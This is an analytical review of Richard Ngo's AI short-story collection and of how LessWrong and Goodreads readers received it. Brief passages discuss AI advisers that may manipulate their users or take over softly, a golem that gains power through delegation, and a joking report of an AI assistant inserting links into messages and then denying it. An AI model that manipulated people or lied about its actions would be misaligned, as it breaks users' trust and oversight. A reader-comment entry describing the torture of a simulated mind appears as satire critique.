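A LessWrong reader who liked the story defended it by arguing that the characters can reflect before each step, and that no boss is threatening to fire them if they refuse. He thought that if someone slowly extends himself with software, the pattern that makes him who he is can carry on in silicon. He added that even if the couple did die along the way, the beings that replaced them care about many of the things we do, which is better than he expects from most futures with advanced AI.

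Other readers took it as horror. One brought up the ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after its owners have replaced every plank. He argued that if they build a house with the planks, they certainly don't have a ship any more. He thought the change began when the hero stopped making decisions with his own brain.

The critics are right that a series of acceptable steps can lead somewhere unacceptable. Suppose each of a hundred changes preserved 99% of what the hero valued about himself. No single change would seem worth refusing, but he would end up with about 37% of what he started with. His approval along the way can't show that the result is acceptable, because he is a slightly different man each time he gives it. We would most like to know what the man at the start thinks, and the story includes his view. When the assistant tells him in their early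 argument that people will stop identifying with their bodies and live in virtual worlds, he replies that his future self might be recognisable, but not in ways anyone wants today.

Some of the steps are also large. The hero can't undo the upload at the hospital the way he can take off a pair of glasses. The story would read the same if the upload failed to carry him over, because the mind that barely feels the transition is the one still running afterwards. The hero is less cautious here than Ngo is about teleporters. The hero's brain is only a small part of him by this point, which makes the risk easier to accept, but he could have kept it, since some of his friends still run part of their thinking through their old bodies out of nostalgia.

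The ending is better evidence for the optimists. When the hivemind splits, he still exists and can make a choice, so joining it hasn't dissolved him. This partly answers a reader who wondered which half of the couple had spiritually died. The ending would be more reassuring if he spent some time alone before going back.

### Are the AIs on his side?

The protagonist depends on the AIs' good faith. His assistant has all the data his glasses ever collected, his meta-self can hear his thoughts, and together they influence what he works on and whom he dates. He raises the possibility of subliminal messages once but never finds out whether there are any. One reader thought he came across as a puppet and compared the story to Scott Alexander's "The Whispering Earring", in which an earring always gives good advice and its wearers lead enviable lives while the thinking parts of their brains waste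 away. Another reader said he would be halfway comfortable with the early stages only if the software ran offline and entirely under his control, and perhaps not even then.

Someone else reasoned that either people must have solved alignment before these events, or the AIs have taken over so softly that nobody has noticed. The text is consistent with both. It also doesn't explain why the hero still has a job talking to software users when AIs understand people so well, or where the AIs have gone by the end.

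In the story, the couple's minds intertwine like the roots of two trees. One reader objected that real forests are slow-moving "murder systems" in which trees choke their neighbours, and said he couldn't tell whether Ngo favoured the future he had described. Ngo answered that he is a romantic, in the sense that he thinks symbiosis can bring arbitrarily large gains to anyone careful and skilful enough. He said very few people are skilful enough now, so he wanted to show AI supplying most of the skill. He thinks trees strangle each other because they aren't intelligent enough to cooperate.

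That plausibly explains what goes wrong between two people in love who both fear rejection. It is less comforting when applied to an adviser far cleverer than the person it advises, because greater skill would also make the adviser better at strangling.

### Who controls the edits?

The two stories use much the same technology. "Discord" splits Acevedo into personalities that hate each other, while the programmer's scanner helps reconcile parts of him that were already in conflict. Each edit needs the programmer's approval, and he remembers it afterwards. Acevedo's copies have none of these protections, and the courts in "Lena" took away even the original Acevedo's right to object.

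The programmer also doesn't manage to ask everyone. He runs copies of parts of his mind for some time before he can save their memories, and he never learns whether they objected. His three children exist because their parent chose three merges out of many, though ordinary parents don't get a child's permission either.

Ngo also doesn't say who owns the machines, though the hero's happy ending depends on decent property law as well as decent AIs. By the middle of the story, a detailed model of his brain is stored in the cloud. If a company held the rights to it, or a judge ruled as the courts did on Acevedo, somebody could enter a copy of him in a contest.

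Ngo gives very little space to people who decline to merge. He mentions that billions stay in their bodies or upload as individuals, and that more and more of them then join hiveminds. Nobody forces them, but the hero's experience suggests that refusing would put them at a disadvantage. He learned the image language after his friend outclassed him, and started using the prediction service because he couldn't keep up at work. A reader who was hopeful about the story still expected those who stayed as they were to be left behind, though perhaps happily.

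In *Book Announcement*, Ngo named the struggle to hold on to an identity as the thread connecting the collection, but his research suggests a slightly different view of that struggle. If every mind is a society of sub-agents, as he argued on Manifold, the hero was never a single thing that merging could destroy. The hero's hivemind is a similar society with more members, and it also has trouble making decisions. The important question would then be whether the members can object and leave. The hero's hivemind meets that standard when it splits to let them choose, but "Discord" does not.

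People in Ngo's layered future could also opt out by staying in the layer that changes least. "The Gentle Romance" appears to have such a layer, but Ngo never shows it, so we don't learn whether the people in it are content or what they could do if the hiveminds wanted their planet.

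## How have alignment readers and others received the stories?

LessWrong readers have raised most of the objections to Ngo's plots, but they generally like his fiction a lot. The collection has since reached people who care less about alignment, and at least one of them found it baffling.

### A prize and a film

Ngo's "The King and the Golem" won the $1,500 first prize in the 2023 AI Fables Writing Contest. The organisers received between 33 and 40 submissions in about two months, depending on how they counted. The entrants included both regular writers and people new to fiction. The judges liked how the story explored trust in people, tools and beliefs, and how hard it is to verify that anything deserves trust. They also noted its subtler point that trusting nothing has consequences too.

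Alexander Wales took second prize with "The Oracle and the Agent". The judges praised it for showing how easily people defer to a better-than-human decision-maker, and how small mistakes can end in calamity even when each decision is reasonable. The golem in Ngo's story gains power in much the same way, through a series of sensible delegations. Since the judges were looking for fables about AI, Ngo's prize is decent evidence that his story expresses the alignment problem clearly to people who already know about it, but weaker evidence that it would convince a newcomer.

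The fable probably reached more newcomers as a film. Rational Animations, a YouTube channel that specialises in animated videos about AI risk and similar subjects, released *The King and the Golem* on 8 November 2024. The animators cut only some dialogue tags, such as "he said", from Ngo's text.

LessWrong commenters praised the animation, and one called the original story memorable and useful for thinking. Another wondered how far a fable can depart from the details of real AI before it loses what matters. Ngo's fable, with its handwritten scroll, departs a long way from those details but keeps the king's difficulty.

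### How LessWrong readers voted

"The ants and the grasshopper" is by far the most popular of these stories on LessWrong. By June 2026, it had 496 karma, the score that posts earn from readers' votes, and only four other posts from 2023 had more. "The King and the Golem" had 196 in April 2026, and "Masterpiece" had 167 that February. "Succession" had 159 in June 2025, but it had 48 comments, more than any of the other three. It includes fuel calculations, which give LessWrong readers a lot to argue about.

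Ngo also writes comedy for the same readers. In February 2024 he posted "Every 'Every Bay Area House Party' Bay Area House Party", a parody of Scott Alexander's satires about San Francisco's tech scene. Within a week Ricki Heicklen posted a mock rebuttal, "Contra Ngo et al.", which by May 2025 had 186 points to the original's 181.

Karma mostly reflects readers' first impressions of a post. LessWrong also holds a yearly review, in which members vote on which older posts have had lasting value. According to *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*, LessWrong users wrote 6,264 posts that year and nominated 662 of them. Of these, 209 received at least one written review and a positive vote total, and the site features the top 50. Only 408 people voted, and long-standing members' votes counted several times as much as newcomers'.

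"The ants and the grasshopper" came 20th, which put it in the featured group. *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's influential paper on finding interpretable features inside a language model, came 74th. The comparison slightly favors the story, because the LessWrong post about the paper was only a short link to it. Two more of Ngo's stories appear in the *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*, with "The Soul Key" 91st and "The King and the Golem" 123rd. The prizewinning fable missed the featured group by a wide margin, but it still placed in the top 2% of everything posted that year.

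These are good results for short stories on a site that consists mainly of essays and research. Another writer whose fiction reached the final round admitted on LessWrong that they almost didn't post it, because fiction is so unusual there that they found it hard to see the point. Fables are more readily accepted. *Parables & Fables*, an index edited by Ravid, niplav and Multicore, lists 53 such posts, including some by Yudkowsky and Alexander, with "The ants and the grasshopper" second. Fables give readers who want an argument something to take away, which may be why Ngo's most popular story is also one of his least realistic.

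### Do alignment writers use the stories?

Alignment researchers don't seem to use Ngo's stories much in their own arguments. Papers or essays that build on one are hard to find, and most of the serious discussion has stayed in the comments under the stories. One likely reason is that researchers can discuss the treacherous turn directly, without using a story about a golem. The story makes the problem easier to imagine and remember, but it contains no new evidence to cite.

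In a long Goodreads review of "The Gentle Romance" and "Tinker", one reader asked what would happen if the technology for merging minds arrived long after AGI. People would be economically useless in the meantime, and the reader expected their loss of purpose to speed up work on merging. Once some people had merged, the reader thought, almost everyone else would have to join the digital society or become irrelevant.

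In Ngo's story, each upgrade reaches the hero about when he needs it, so he never faces a long gap between them, and he keeps his job for a surprisingly long time. If the glasses had arrived three decades before the neural lace, he might have spent the years between them unemployed and been much less able to refuse the lace. The order in which the technologies arrive could matter as much to his freedom as the safeguards on any one of them.

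### Playing along with "Masterpiece"

"Masterpiece" drew the strangest comment thread, because many readers responded with their own entries to the story's competition. One entry, "Breathless", is a copy of Acevedo who believes that nobody can run any other copy while he holds his breath. Its creator adjusted the simulation so that the copy feels extreme oxygen deprivation without passing out, and reports that with "proper encouragement" he lasts 41 days, 7 hours and 3 minutes. By the end he is barely coherent and convinced that he has succeeded. The entry ends with the claim that the findings should be useful to future researchers.

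Another reader's entry runs the 1993 computer game Doom inside Acevedo's head. Players move by making him think about eight concepts, including death, money and plants, and finishing the game earns a $5,000 bounty. A friendly review in reply noted that letting him sleep corrupts the game data and that mentioning cute animals makes the movement stutter. In "Turing", Acevedo must simulate a computer running a compressed copy of himself at one ten-thousandth of normal speed. A few entries were gentler. "MMDo2Little" communicates with other species from a patch of the Black Forest, where local foragers' health has apparently improved.

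"Judge Meta-MMAcevedo" was a copy trained to judge the contest, and a commenter judged the story in character. The mock judges gave the story 5 out of 10 for technique because its methods were mostly standard, 7 for novelty and 9 for artistry. They were pleased that it made them confront how easily a machine could do their work. Another reader would have rejected the story because the copy didn't have something like Cotard's syndrome, a delusion in which people believe that they are dead or don't exist.

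Ngo wrote the story as a call for entries, which makes it easy for readers to respond this way. The three criteria focus on craft. None of them covers what Acevedo experiences, so readers who follow them can discuss a copy's torment in detail without considering whether to stop it.

The commenters were joking about a fictional man, so it would be unfair to call them callous, and the best of them understood the satire very well. "Breathless" is horrible because its author turned Acevedo's wish to protect his other copies into a way to torture him, then described the result in the cheerful tone of a lab report. But the thread makes the contest in the story more believable. Clever people can become absorbed in a technical challenge without hating anyone, and Ngo's organisers don't seem to hate Acevedo either.

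Some commenters played along with the fiction. One reader admitted that they had almost believed the contest was real and had needed some research to discover that "qualia splintering" was a made-up term. Others replied that this reader was "MMASoul", an edited copy under the delusion that the competition was fictional, and said they would have to start over. A later comment reported that copy number 40 had clicked on the link to "Lena" and needed a reset.

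One reader wrote that "Masterpiece" caused more visceral dread than any of Ngo's other stories, because something like it seemed bound to happen by default. This gut reaction assumes that uploading will work and that the law will fail to protect uploads. The second assumption is easier to believe, given how little Ngo had to change about ordinary arts competitions.

Another reader hoped people would invent mind-melding first, since they might not allow the worst of these states if they could feel them themselves. Someone else complained, perhaps jokingly, that Microsoft's Copilot assistant had begun adding links to "Masterpiece" to random messages and then denying it.

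### Praise for the collection, and who gave it

Encour Press promoted Ngo's book with two endorsements. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote that the stories push him to think bigger. Hannu Rajaniemi, who wrote the science fiction novel *The Quantum Thief*, argued that real AI systems have made countless old ideas about fictional AIs obsolete, so the genre needs writers who have worked with real ones. Publishers print only the endorsements they like, and Ngo used to work at OpenAI, so neither endorsement is much of a guide to what ordinary readers would think. Rajaniemi does give a reason that readers can check against the stories.

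On 22 May 2026, the Goodreads page for Ngo's collection listed 51 ratings, averaging about 4.3 out of five: 30 people gave it five stars, 11 gave four, seven gave three, two gave two and one gave one. Of the 16 entries under the reviews, two came from people who hadn't read the book but wanted to, one of whom thought $19 was a lot for a Kindle edition. The publisher gave away advance copies, and five of the 14 reviewers said they had received free copies.

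Those five weren't equally generous. One gave the book 3.75 stars, and another, whose review also appeared on Substack, gave it four out of five. The small number of ratings is a bigger problem, since ten more two-star ratings would lower the average to 3.9. People who seek out a book of AI stories by an AI researcher are also probably inclined to like it.

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, gave the stories their most enthusiastic endorsement in *Rewarding sci-fi book*, an item in the recommendation newsletter Recomendo. He compared the collection to the classic anthologies he grew up with, praised its technically plausible scenarios and consistent worlds, and said it had more insights per page than any book he had read in a long while.

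Deane Barker picked up Ngo's book because of that recommendation and gave up about three quarters of the way through. "I just didn't get it," he wrote. He thought Ngo told readers as little as possible, started stories in the middle of events and ended them vaguely. He may have understood one story, about a worker who abuses his AI agents, which is evidently "Notes from a Prompt Factory". Barker blamed himself for much of his confusion, but he shouldn't have to, because a reader without a LessWrong regular's background has to work out the concepts and the plot at the same time.

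Readers with the background tend to enjoy the technical detail. The reviewer in *The Gentle Romance Book Review* singled out "Succession" and "Tinker", in which a near-future AI develops computer chips from proteins and carbon nanotubes, and wrote that the numbers in them add up, though LessWrong readers had already caught a probable mistake in "Succession". The same reviewer found "From the Archives", which opens the book, slow and confusing, and thought "Trojan Sky" was slow too. Another reader with a free copy said the opening story gripped them.

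### Complaints about the writing

Goodreads reviewers of Ngo's book also disagreed about its variety. One, a prolific author, gave it three and a half stars and loved "Succession", but thought so many of the stories had similar themes that it was better to read only one or two a day. Two reviewers who received free copies said no two stories felt the same. Both opinions are reasonable, because Ngo constantly changes the form, from fable to contest announcement to space probe's memoir, but keeps returning to minds that copy, merge or lose control of themselves.

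Ahmed, who also gave three and a half stars, thought some of the stories stopped just as they became interesting, as if Ngo trusted his concepts more than his characters. Others struck him as closer to thought experiments with dialogue. This fault matters less in the fables, where the king is only there to ask questions about trust. It is more serious in the stories Ngo groups as traditional, which he says focus on the human side of the future. In "The Gentle Romance", for example, Elena marries the hero and merges with him, but readers learn very little about what she wants.

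Meghan, the reviewer who gave 3.75 stars, said the parable-like style of "The King and the Golem" and "Jacob on the Precipice" pulled her out of the book, though one of the two had impressed the contest judges. She preferred the stories in which machines take control. Another reviewer, Ben, ranked the collection below Ted Chiang's science fiction stories, which also each start from a single idea, but still recommended it. The reviewer who wrote about merging minds took off half a star because the collection relied heavily on Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, a 1999 book of predictions about people joining with computers.

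Readers of Ngo's collection disagree about whether it is hopeful. One called its view of AI realistic but very optimistic. Another read it as a warning about a deal with the devil, in which people trade critical thought for convenience. A third, Gavin, who considers Ngo one of the five best writers on AI, predicted that the title would badly mislead a lot of readers. Ashe Magalhaes told people to stop what they were doing and read the book, and quoted the line about minds intertwining like the roots of two trees. The same image had made a LessWrong reader think of trees strangling each other.

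Sofia, another Goodreads reviewer, enjoyed the book but had a more basic reservation. She thought it captured the dream, common among AI researchers and rationalists, of filling the universe with digital minds, and she wished Ngo had challenged it harder. The Substack reviewer was delighted that the stories closely matched his own expectations, including that most experience will take place in simulations and that our descendants will spread out at the speed of light. He recommended the book to outsiders who want to know what people in AI think is coming. The book probably serves that purpose well, but readers who already share the dream can finish most of the collection without having to defend it.
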